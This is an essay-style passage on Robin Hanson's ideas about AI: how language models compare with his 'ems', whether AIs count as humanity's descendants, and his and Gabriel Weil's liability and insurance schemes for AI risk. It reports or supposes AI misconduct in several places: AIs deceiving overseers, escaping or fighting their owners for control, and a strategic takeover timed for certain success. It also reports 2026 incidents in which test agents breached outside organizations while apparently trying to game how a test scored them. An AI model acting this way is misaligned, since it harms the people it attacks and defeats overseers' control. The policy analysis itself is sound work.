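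Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to imitate human choices in general. For their 2025 paper in Nature, they further trained an open-weight language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in nearly every experiment it did so better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

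Critics replied that good predictions do not make Centaur a model of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to tell Centaur to pick one particular option every time. It often still predicted the original participants' choices, so it seems to have relied partly on patterns in the data instead of following the instructions. Both results fit Yudkowsky's argument that a system can predict people well without working the way they do.

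Tests of "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people, have found weaker matches than Park's study did. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, as were models given only demographic facts. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people.

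These figures are compatible because accuracy can be high when most people give similar answers. If 80 percent of people say yes, a twin that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time but can't identify who will say no. Park's survey also covered the sort of opinions that come up in a long interview, while Peng and Toubia's studies included tasks unlike anything in the data the twins were given.

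Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, recommends that social scientists treat language models as pattern matchers that can fill in gaps between known cases, within stated limits. That is reasonable for survey research, but an em economy requires much more, because an employer who copies the world's best contract lawyer wants her unusual judgment in new cases, which is what the twins captured worst.

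### How reinforcement learning moves models away from people

Most of these imitations depend on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to give a high probability to the word a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, developers instead score the model's own answers and make high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not a person would have written them.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. If p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and r(y) is the answer's score, the best possible result of this training is

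new probability of y ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people would solve a problem by a familiar but faulty method 90 percent of the time and by an odd but correct one 10 percent of the time. The correct method scores 1 and the faulty one 0. With β at 0.5, training raises the odd method from 10 to 45 percent. With β at 0.2, it reaches 94 percent. At 0.1, even a method that people would use once in ten thousand attempts becomes the model's usual choice.

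DeepSeek saw such a drift when it trained R1-Zero, a precursor to R1 that learned to reason through trial and error without first copying worked examples. The model became good at mathematics, but it mixed languages in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded its models for keeping to one language, they did slightly worse on the problems.

Language models may drift away from human methods in some skills before others. Developers also use human ratings as scores, which can make a model more polite or easier to talk to. But trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and customers pay for these skills. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to move furthest from human methods in some of the most valuable work. Hanson expected such changes to come more slowly in an em economy because brains are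 hard to redesign, but language models face no comparable obstacle.

### Copies, short-lived workers and clans

Language models can be copied in almost the same way as the ems in Hanson's society. A company can load the same weights onto more chips and have thousands of identical workers. This is cheaper than copying an em would be, because one loaded set of weights can handle many conversations at once, while each em would need memory for its own changing brain.

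Hanson's spurs, the copies that exist for a single task, closely resemble the AI agents programmers now use. One copy of a model divides a job into parts and starts other copies to do them. Each gets written instructions, returns its result and stops. Like Hanson's software developer, the first copy has to rely on the others' notes. Models also tend to make more mistakes as the record of a long task grows, so it often helps to start a fresh copy with a short summary, much as Hanson's employers would replace a tired em with a rested one.

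Model families resemble clans in some ways. All copies of one version have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a customer who has used one knows what to expect from the others. The company that made them has a reputation to protect, as a clan would. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred people, and far fewer companies than that supply most of the leading models. But a clan would keep its founder's character for thousands of years of em experience, whereas companies replace their models within months, and the next version may behave quite differently.

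Language models are also generalists. Hanson expected specialists to outcompete copies of a single em, and he expected that nobody could merge what those copies learned separately. So far, the same general models write code, translate and answer legal questions, and developers can use the work of many copies to train the next version. In both respects, language models fit Shulman's superorganisms better than Hanson's market of specialists.

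The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, that a fully automated firm could copy its best engineer, or the team that made its last product succeed, for the price of the computing power. He imagined Google spending $100 billion a year to run an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that could study every part of the company and plan in enormous detail. Hanson also expected a single fast em to replace many managers, but Patel's AI executive could absorb what all its copies had learned, which no em could do.

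If this works, a company whose models do more work will also learn more from it, which would help a leader stay ahead. Rivals could still train on its models' answers, but they would not see its internal record of what had failed. But Patel was describing firms that do not exist yet. In another essay that year, he wrote that one main reason to expect slower progress is that models cannot keep learning on the job as a new employee does.

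### No person, no wage and no property

An em would remember a childhood, keep friends and expect a future. A copy of a language model normally starts each job with no memory of earlier ones, apart from any notes its user or developer supplies. Much of The Age of Em is about what people do with a continuing life, such as falling in love, saving and planning for retirement, so those chapters apply little to language models. Shulman's story about the Alices, who rebel against deletion, also applies little, because a model would not be defending a life it remembered, though it might still resist being switched off if it had learned to pursue a goal.

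Language models, unlike ems, do not earn wages. In Hanson's scenario, em wages stop falling when no suitable em will agree to be copied for less. A language model's agreement is not needed, and customers pay the company that runs it. Competition can push the price down toward the cost of computing, although a company with a clearly better model can charge more. In Hanson's growth model, the limit on human wages depends only on what the machine costs to use, so it is the same whoever receives the money.

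Ownership makes a larger difference. Hanson argued that ems would respect human property because they would need the same laws to protect their own. Language models own nothing, so they have no such stake in the law, but the companies and shareholders that own them do. That stake protects other owners as long as people control the models. If the models escaped that control, Hanson's argument would give less reason to expect them to respect human property than it gives for ems, who would have savings of their own to lose.

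Ems would also inherit human motives, because they would be copies of human brains. A language model is trained on millions of texts about jealousy, ambition and love and can write as someone who feels them, but predicting such text does not require it to feel or want anything. Further training then rewards whatever conduct the developer prefers. How much human motivation and behaviour remains affects whether AIs deserve to be called humanity's heirs and how far anyone can reuse Hanson's method. He could apply a century of research on tired workers and ageing artists to ems because they would be people. A model that can recall 256 digits may not tire, bargain or take risks as people do, so researchers would have to measure these habits in the models directly.

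## The argument that AIs are humanity's descendants

Hanson thinks people should regard advanced AIs as their descendants, even if the AIs turn out very different from humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a similar idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which intelligent machines carry on human culture after overtaking the people who built them. Hanson borrowed the phrase for his 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, and credited it to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

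Hanson had already described what such machines might inherit in "Two Visions Of Heritage", a December 2008 post in his collection with Yudkowsky. He defined humanity's heritage as all the innovations accumulated in cells, minds and the habits of hunters, farmers and industrial workers. These innovations carry beliefs and values. People switch to newer parts of the heritage when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson expected ems to replace biological brains in the same way, and thought people might later build AIs by moving the content of human minds into new architectures. He expected values to keep changing throughout these transitions.

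Hanson contrasted this with the future he thought Yudkowsky imagined, in which one brilliant team designs a mind that reinvents everything for itself but permanently keeps the values the team gave it. Almost everything else humanity has accumulated could then disappear.

### Hanson's premises

Hanson developed the argument in several essays in 2023, including *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Put together, it runs as follows.

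1. Human culture can take very different forms. Over the past 100,000 years it has changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
2. That pace will probably increase more than fifty-fold within about a century.
3. Even without AI, people will therefore soon have descendants with very different values. These descendants will be more powerful than their ancestors and may live alongside them.
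4. A person's descendants are whoever inherits the things that shape that person's behavior. For at least ten thousand years, these have been mostly culture and not DNA.
5. Developers give AIs much of human culture, such as laughter, friendship, art, markets and law, so that AIs can work among people. AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
6. AIs are therefore descendants too. Anyone who accepts strange and powerful human descendants but dreads AI ones is mostly afraid of change, or is treating AIs as a hostile out-group.

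Hanson calls the out-group reaction "othering". He compares it to opposing all space travel for fear that settlers would eventually outnumber the people who stayed on Earth and might kill them. Hanson thinks this fear is a mistake, since nobody lives in space yet and the settlers would be our own descendants. In his view, AIs are also our descendants, and they will settle the much larger space of possible minds.

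Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. With AI, that exception might cover nearly everyone, because biological children cannot redesign their minds as machines can. People who expect their children to become ems would have less reason to worry.

Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which he says favors creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. But selection favors this help only if the descendants carry copies of whatever made their parents helpful. If some birds raised chicks taken at random from the whole species, the habit would take effort without spreading their own genes, and it would tend to die out. Hanson could answer that AIs will inherit the attitudes of the culture that welcomed them. That would explain how a welcoming attitude might become common, but not show that it was right.

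### Two meanings of doom

Hanson predicts that AIs will probably not kill people or take their property. He also makes the moral judgment that it would not be a catastrophe if AIs outcompeted humans and came to run civilization. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could expect humans to survive in comfort and still regard their loss of influence as a disaster.

| Hanson's argument | Does it suggest that AIs will spare humans? | Does it suggest that AI successors would be acceptable? |
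|---|---|---|
| Most innovations are small, so no single AI will take over | Yes | No |
| Competition, testing and law restrain AIs | Yes | No |
| AIs will think roughly like people | Partly | Yes, if they keep what people value |
| AIs inherit human culture | No | Yes |
| Human values would change greatly anyway | No | Yes, if people should accept such changes |

Hanson made the forecast in a March 2023 post, *AI Risk, Again*. Managers and political leaders already take some benefits at the expense of the people they serve. Large organizations are in effect more intelligent than any individual, but competition between them keeps these losses tolerable. Hanson thought AIs would be harder for humans to supervise, but that humans could live well even if the losses doubled or quadrupled. If managers now take 5 percent of what a firm produces and AIs took 20 percent, the owners' share would fall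 from 95 to 80 percent. An economy doubling every three months would make up that loss in about three weeks.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also for Quillette, he added that law and social disapproval prevent violence more than kindness does. Working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their savings, but anyone who joined in would have to fear becoming the next target. He had used the same reasoning to argue that ems would respect human property, and it has the same weaknesses here.

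*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply on LessWrong, disputes Hanson's forecast. It compares advanced AI to a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth, it argues, one should study the physics of the explosion, because the length of past economic transitions would be no help. The reply also argues that people's success in controlling organizations is little evidence that they could control something far more intelligent. It adds that Hanson's forecasts about ems and AI-run firms describe a world where humans have already survived superhuman AI, which is the point in dispute.

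A commenter who was evidently Hanson replied that the critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve, and could not use an AI's eventual superintelligence to explain why its owners had failed to notice its early growth. Another commenter answered that developers had no good way to measure dangerous abilities during training. Hanson's point is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single AI, but humans could also lose their protection gradually. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that law will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power. A reader replied to Carlsmith that AIs may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else.

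Humans could also lose their central place without theft or violence. Hanson expects AIs' share of wealth to grow if they are more patient or productive than people. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percent a year while human wealth grows 3 percent. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. If both grew fifty times as fast, this would take less than five years. Humans would be richer than ever but would no longer run most of the world.

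The descendants argument supports accepting such an outcome, but it weakens the forecast that humans will be safe. In a more recent post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson observes that descendants have usually become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and he expects the same of AIs. He had warned earlier, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, that a peaceful retirement for older minds was "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

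### Do AIs inherit enough?

Human children inherit culture, but they also inherit brains that make them feel pain, seek company, get bored and usually love their own children. Every culture in Hanson's 100,000-year record consisted of people with such brains. The record therefore shows how far values can change while these drives stay in place, but not what happens without them.

Hanson noted that most people who responded to him worried far more about AIs with different values than about humans with different values, because they assumed humans would still share more of what they cared about. He complained that they could not explain why. Shared biology is an obvious explanation. He also pointed out that human descendants must be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations if they are right, even when culture changes very fast, and he asked how sure they were of that.

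Hanson answers that developers will design AIs to think and act roughly like people, because AIs have to fill jobs that people created. Carlsmith objects that Hanson is too quick to infer human-like values from the ability to fit into the human economy. A translation program can do a translator's job without caring about books or readers. The experiments on imitating people also found that a model can predict human choices well without working the way a human mind does.

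Hanson wrote that the firms that make AIs and their customers "roughly" choose the values AIs act on. One reader of *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023* agreed, because GPT-4 behaved much better after its final training than the raw model reportedly had. Another reader thought developers could not choose an AI's values even roughly with present methods. Better behavior shows that developers can influence what a model does in situations like those they train and test it on, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do with much more power. Hanson replies that people too may behave strangely in new situations, or deceive others when they can get away with it, which is why organizations keep testing and watching them.

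Yudkowsky has another reason to doubt that a rough resemblance is enough. He thinks human value is fragile, so losing even one part of it could ruin the future. For example, a powerful mind that shared most human motives but never got bored might fill the universe with copies of a single pleasant experience. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and others who share his fears are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs, so his concern is not that the mind would run on silicon.

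### Drift over centuries and a break within one lifetime

Past changes in values mostly took many generations, so few people had to live among descendants whose values they could not understand. Hanson replies that this will change even without AI. If change came fifty times faster than it does now, forty years would bring 2,000 years' worth, about as much as has occurred since the Roman Empire. Grandparents and grandchildren might then be unable to understand each other's values, even if both were human.

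This reply depends on what causes the faster pace. Hanson's *AI Risk, Again* names AI, perhaps in the form of ems, as the most likely cause of the next jump in growth. Without AI, there is little reason to expect values to change fifty times faster, so he cannot assume that people would have faced such strange descendants anyway. The comparison is stronger for ems, who would start with human minds and could live through thousands of years of cultural change in a few calendar years.

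If Hanson is right, human descendants would also have values that present people would find horrifying. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try to influence human values as well. We cannot tell from the comparison between AIs and human descendants whether to accept both or worry about both. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, even modest differences between humans could matter enormously, which makes worrying about both more reasonable.

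Hanson dislikes the idea of AIs that are completely aligned with human wishes, which he describes as "enslaved or mind-controlled". Carlsmith answers with the example of a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. If someone diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The example is a good defense of choosing what kind of mind to create, but it does not justify controlling an AI that already exists and has its own wishes. Hanson thinks people should not enslave AIs that could plausibly resent it, partly because they might revolt.

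Hanson also asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being, even one that wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad that nobody had replaced its values. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad after careful reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have welcomed its abolition if someone had explained why he was wrong.

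Hanson cannot give this answer, because he thinks competition and chance have changed values much more than reasoning has. If the modern world would still horrify the Greeks after they fully understood it, they would have had good reason to want more control over their descendants. Carlsmith nevertheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort with one generation trying to determine the values of all later ones.

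### Living people and successors who feel nothing

People can regard AIs as their descendants without agreeing to be killed by them, just as a mother can expect her children to outlive her without agreeing to let them kill her. If AIs killed everyone now alive, a splendid machine civilization would not compensate the victims, who would not be there to enjoy it. Hanson points out that ancestors have typically sacrificed a great deal for their descendants' prosperity. But parents usually choose what to give up and for whom, whereas a few companies are building AIs on everyone's behalf. The idea of descent does not answer this objection, so Hanson's strongest reply is his forecast that humans will survive and keep their property.

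The successors might also lack consciousness. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson admits that people have almost no data on which physical systems have experiences. He replies that the problem is not unique to AI, since people might also lose consciousness by changing their own bodies and brains, and that larger changes carry more risk. But by that reasoning AIs carry a much greater risk than children do. People are confident that their children are conscious because the children have brains like their own, a reason that does not apply to computer chips.

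Caplan welcomed the idea of unconscious ems, but he assumed that humans would still be there to enjoy the wealth. If unconscious machines replaced humans altogether, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. A small chance of this could outweigh large benefits, especially if nobody could reverse the change.

Successors might also have experiences but care about nothing people would recognize as worthwhile. When critics ask Hanson whether he would accept a universe full of paperclips, he generally answers that AI values will not be so alien. His willingness to accept AI successors therefore seems to depend partly on a prediction about what they will value. If that prediction is wrong, calling them descendants gives little reason to accept them.

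### Hanson's worry about human culture

Hanson has since come to believe that human culture is going wrong, a problem he calls cultural drift. He argues that until a few centuries ago the world had many cultures that changed slowly and had to compete to survive. For example, if a thousand villages had different rules for storing grain, those with bad rules would go hungry or copy their neighbors, so good rules would spread even if nobody knew why they worked. If every village adopted the same rule and outside help prevented famine, a harmful change could last much longer.

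Hanson thinks competition still corrects mistakes in business but no longer in friendship, parenting or government. The interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* treats this loss of correction as a threat to civilization. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which Hanson says he feels "betrayed and adrift" and can no longer be loyal to his own culture.

This worry fits the descendants argument in one way, because a future without AI looks less safe if human culture is already failing. Hanson expects competition to eventually discipline the rest of culture again, probably through large companies, and thinks AIs or ems working for subsistence wages could hasten this. He has become somewhat more optimistic about solving drift if human-level AI or ems arrive before the present civilization falls.

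Hanson's current view of cultural change weakens the argument. In 2023 he treated changing values as normal and criticized people who feared them. He now regards some changes as serious mistakes and feels about them much as his critics feel about AI. He could reply that he objects only to changes that make a culture less able to survive. But survival is a poor measure of value, because a civilization that made nothing but paperclips might survive very well.

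AIs that learn from a failing culture would also inherit its faults. Competition might remove those faults, but it would keep friendship, laughter or democracy only where they helped AIs compete. Hanson can't be confident both that strong competition will reshape AI culture and that AIs will pass on what he values in his own culture.

### What evidence could bear on the moral claim?

Experiments can test some of the facts behind Hanson's argument, though not whether people ought to accept AI successors. Researchers could train a series of models, each partly on the output of the one before, and measure how well they preserve human traits. If each generation kept 95 percent of a trait, about 60 percent would remain after ten generations and about 8 percent after fifty. Surveys repeated over decades could measure how quickly human values change, but not AI values. A well-tested theory of consciousness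 would help even more, because it could show whether the successors would feel anything.

Opinion surveys could also show whether people want AI successors. The results would be relevant to who should decide the matter, but a majority can be wrong about what is good.

If invaders adopted a nation's language, laws and music and then killed its people, they would be descendants of the people they killed by Hanson's definition. Hardly anyone would conclude that the victims had no right to resist, so inheriting a culture cannot be enough to make replacement morally acceptable.

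A gentler example is much harder to judge. Suppose people live long, comfortable lives, choose to have few children and gradually leave the world to conscious machines they know and like. Even if they agreed on every fact, some people would see this as a successful inheritance and others would see it as the loss of humanity.

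## Liability and insurance in place of regulation

Hanson sees AIs as humanity's descendants, but he still thinks their makers should pay for the harm they cause. In "Wrapping Up", a December 2008 post in his collection with Yudkowsky, he compared AIs to pit bulls, which he thought the law should let people raise only if they could pay for the injuries the dogs might cause. AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm. Developers and insurers who feared a large bill would test for dangerous behavior and slow down when necessary.

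Hanson knew that liability and insurance would not satisfy Yudkowsky, because he thought Yudkowsky feared that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all greatly underestimate the danger of a new AI. Liability also cannot compensate for a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to collect damages. To get around this, Hanson proposed in 2023 that courts charge developers much more for small accidents that resemble the start of a large one.

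### Damages that rise with the warning signs

Hanson set out the scheme in *Foom Liability*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought a foom unlikely, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and do little harm if it was low. A foom requires many specific things to go wrong together, so he expected many near misses for every catastrophe. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owner's control without being able to do much damage.

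Liability would be strict, so developers would pay for the harm their AIs caused even if they had been careful. They would also have to carry insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) · F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
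- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deliberately deceived people.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Hanson left M and F open to negotiation. Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2, and an AI causes $10 million of losses by misleading a company's customers. The developer would owe $44 million if only the AI's agency and deception contributed, $176 million if broad abilities and negligent monitoring also contributed, and $2.8 billion if all eight conditions did.

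The fixed sum matters when an AI does something alarming but causes little harm. If five conditions contribute to a loss of only $10,000, the developer owes about $32 million. Without the fixed sum, it would owe $320,000.

A reader pointed out in the comments on Overcoming Bias that, because of the exponent, defendants would try to divide one accident into several. If a court treated the $176 million case as two separate $5 million losses with two conditions each, the total would fall to $48 million. The formula also gives every condition the same weight, although an AI that fights its owner for control is surely more worrying than one that can do many kinds of work.

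### Why developers underpay for risk

Suppose a company has $50 billion, including its insurance, and its new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. A precaution that costs $500 million and halves the risk would save the world $5 billion on average, but the company only $25 million.

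Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in an essay for Noema that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the threat of larger damages would have no further effect. Victims may not even receive everything the company has left, because American bankruptcy law ranks most injury claims below those of secured lenders, as *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* points out.

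When many victims never win a lawsuit, economists' standard remedy is to increase the damages paid to those who do. If only one in four victims wins, a company that pays each winner's actual losses pays for only a quarter of the harm it does. Quadrupling the awards makes the company pay the full amount. Hanson and Weil apply this reasoning to disasters that courts could never deal with afterwards, by having the developer pay for those risks in advance through extra damages for smaller accidents.

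### Weil's calculation

Weil wants juries to estimate the risk itself, rather than count warning signs as in Hanson's formula. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

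With M at $1 million and F at 2, Hanson's formula would set damages at only $88 million if agency, deception and negligent monitoring all contributed. Raising F to about 5.7 would match Weil's figure, but damages for an accident of the same size with all eight conditions would then be about $12 trillion, which nobody could pay. Any choice of F implies an estimate of how much each warning sign adds to the risk, so Hanson's policy still depends on the kind of judgment he hoped to avoid.

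Weil said on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast that Hanson had wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan 2024). Weil called the formula fairly arbitrary and noted that several of its conditions are matters of degree. A court would still have to decide whether an AI that helped write its successor's code was "self-improving". Weil would accept a fixed formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well enough.

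Weil also has a rule for dividing the punitive damages when an AI causes several kinds of harm, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With some of his letters changed, it is

S = U · (c / C) · (e / E)

S is the plaintiff's share, and U is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. C is the total expected harm that courts can deal with, and c is the plaintiff's own loss. The elasticity e measures how much the risk of disaster falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury, and E is the average of e over all such injuries.

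Suppose U is $2 billion, and the AI caused $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million through billing errors. If the elasticity e is 1 for deception and 0.2 for billing errors, the people it deceived share $1.67 billion and those harmed by billing errors share $0.33 billion. The developer therefore has much more to gain from preventing deception than from preventing billing errors. This is an advantage over a simple fine, although nobody yet has a reliable way to measure these elasticities.

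### Would there be a warning?

Both schemes depend on accidents small enough for a court to handle. In Weil's example, the developer pays the right amount only if such an accident is almost certain to happen before a catastrophe. If the chance is one in ten, a $2 billion award costs the developer only $200 million on average. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion. The rarer such accidents are, the larger each award has to be, until awards become too large to collect.

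A reader of Hanson's post argued that people who fear a foom do not expect near misses. An AI clever enough to take over would realize that its chances were improving and wait until it was almost sure to succeed, which would not take long if its abilities were growing very quickly. Hanson replied that if near misses were rare, lawsuits would be rare too, and the policy would have only a modest effect on the industry. That answers the complaint about cost, but it also means that the scheme would be least effective in a foom without near misses, which is Yudkowsky's main fear. Yudkowsky nevertheless said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide.

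Developers could also remove the warnings without removing the danger, for instance by training an AI out of petty deception while leaving its aims unchanged. Weil accepts this risk, so he gives great weight to the elasticities. Companies might also hide near misses. One reader suggested rewarding employees who reveal them. Hanson's own answer was that a company can't be sure which near misses will stay secret, so it has to try to prevent them all.

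### Judges, insurers and borders

Weil expects juries to hear rival experts and choose a figure, as they already do for pain and suffering. They would have to decide how a reasonable developer would have estimated the risk before the accident, which is hard when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. He argues that random errors do little damage as long as awards are right on average.

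Random errors in jury awards preserve developers' incentive to be careful only if developers can pay the awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but juries are equally likely to award $0.2 billion or $3.8 billion. A company worth $2 billion would pay the small award in full but could pay only $2 billion of the large one. Its average payment would be $1.1 billion, so it would have too little reason to be careful.

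Compulsory insurance is meant to add a more cautious decision-maker, since an insurer that ignores a danger loses its own money. But Weil understood the largest policies to stop at around $10 billion, enough to compensate for about a thousand deaths at the value American regulators put on a life. An insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about harm above its policy's limit. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurance against punitive damages, and they would have to change the law before premiums could reflect the risks that concern Weil most.

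A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first saw Hanson's scheme as almost a total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause. Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance program that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its effective computing power. The government could offer more cover than private insurers. However, Weil argues that basing the fee on computing power treats careful and careless developers alike.

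Large insurance requirements could also work against the competitive industry Hanson expects. Alphabet could set aside tens of billions of dollars more easily than a new company could get insured. Developers might also stop releasing open-weight models for fear of liability. Weil thinks the original developer could be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. Rivals would then have fewer ways to catch up, and a policy meant to make a local explosion less dangerous could help one project get ahead. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring less insurance for less capable models, as Weil proposes.

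Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. An American who wins a case against a Chinese developer may be unable to collect, and Weil doubts that the two countries will agree to enforce each other's judgments. Some harms have no clear defendant even within one country. If one company's open model helps its rivals, and a worried competitor then releases an unsafe system too early, a court is unlikely to hold the first company liable.

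### The case for rules in advance

Supporters of prior regulation want governments to check dangerous systems before anyone uses them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They doubted that liability could deal with very large harms, and warned that courts develop new rules slowly and that reckless developers may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. A regulator can also stop developers who have too little money to be deterred by damages.

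Hanson's main objection is that people will understand the problem better later, and that effort spent on it now has other uses, as he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). This favors liability over rules written before anyone knows which precautions work, because liability lets developers choose their precautions as they learn more. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2019 because AI agents have since attacked real organizations.

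Weil adds that regulators know less than developers. They can enforce established safety practices but cannot order a company to invent better ones. Strict liability rewards such inventions because a developer pays less when its system does less harm. Weil also rejects the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The act capped the liability of American nuclear plant operators and required them to insure up to the cap, leaving the public to bear the rest. Weil argues that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers should bear the largest risks themselves.

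Strict liability may leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it prevents few accidents. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that many victims already have insurance for their injuries. Strict liability makes companies buy a second layer of cover, which customers pay for through higher prices.

The two approaches can also work together. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much insurance a system needs instead of approving or banning it. The developer could go ahead if it found an insurer willing to cover that amount at an affordable price. The regulator would still have to estimate the worst plausible harm in advance, but an insurer with money at stake would check the developer's precautions. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability could be useful but would not resolve his larger concerns, according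 to openparliament.ca. His caution is reasonable, because liability cannot help much if developers and insurers both believe that a dangerous system is safe.

### The law in late 2026

People harmed by AI can already sue in the United States. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains, no law exempts software in general from liability, and courts have held that Snap could be liable for an app feature that displayed its user's speed. But winning is difficult because a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and "not building the system" does not count. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but never whether the trip was necessary.

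Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could add some kinds of AI to the list without changing the law much. His proposal for punitive damages would require a larger change, because courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for making a defendant pay for a disaster that never happened. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to make this change, so he places more hope in legislation.

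Legislators have moved both to expand and to limit liability for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised European directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Three months earlier, Cynthia Lummis had introduced a bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models.

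California's SB 813 was signed in September 2026. As first proposed in 2025, it would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if an independent body had certified their AI. Such a defense encourages developers to meet the certifier's standard but gives them little reason to exceed it. Hanson's scheme would keep them liable even if they met every standard.

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If many insurers refuse cover, compulsory insurance would effectively ban every developer that could not set aside enough money of its own.

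### What the 2026 break-ins might have cost

Two sets of incidents in 2026 resembled the near misses Hanson had in mind. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured security tests. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another test that month.

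An organization in this position pays for its own investigation and repairs unless the AI company compensates it or a court orders payment. American product liability would help little, because it covers products that a company sells, and these systems were still being tested. Negligence may be easier to prove than Weil generally expects, since a badly configured test is a specific mistake the developer could have avoided.

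Suppose such a break-in cost its victim $2 million, with M at $1 million and F at 2. The AI clearly acted as an agent, so OpenAI would owe at least $6 million under Hanson's formula. If a court decided that broad abilities, deception, negligent monitoring and theft had also contributed, OpenAI would owe $96 million. The company has tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue, so that might not change its behavior much. With F at 5, the same five conditions would bring the total to $9.4 billion.

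Under Weil's proposal, the damages would depend on how likely the test was to cause a catastrophe. For a $1 trillion disaster, a one-in-100,000 chance would add $10 million, and a one-in-1,000 chance would add $1 billion. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow aim were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a jury would have to consider how sure the company could have been of that before the test began.

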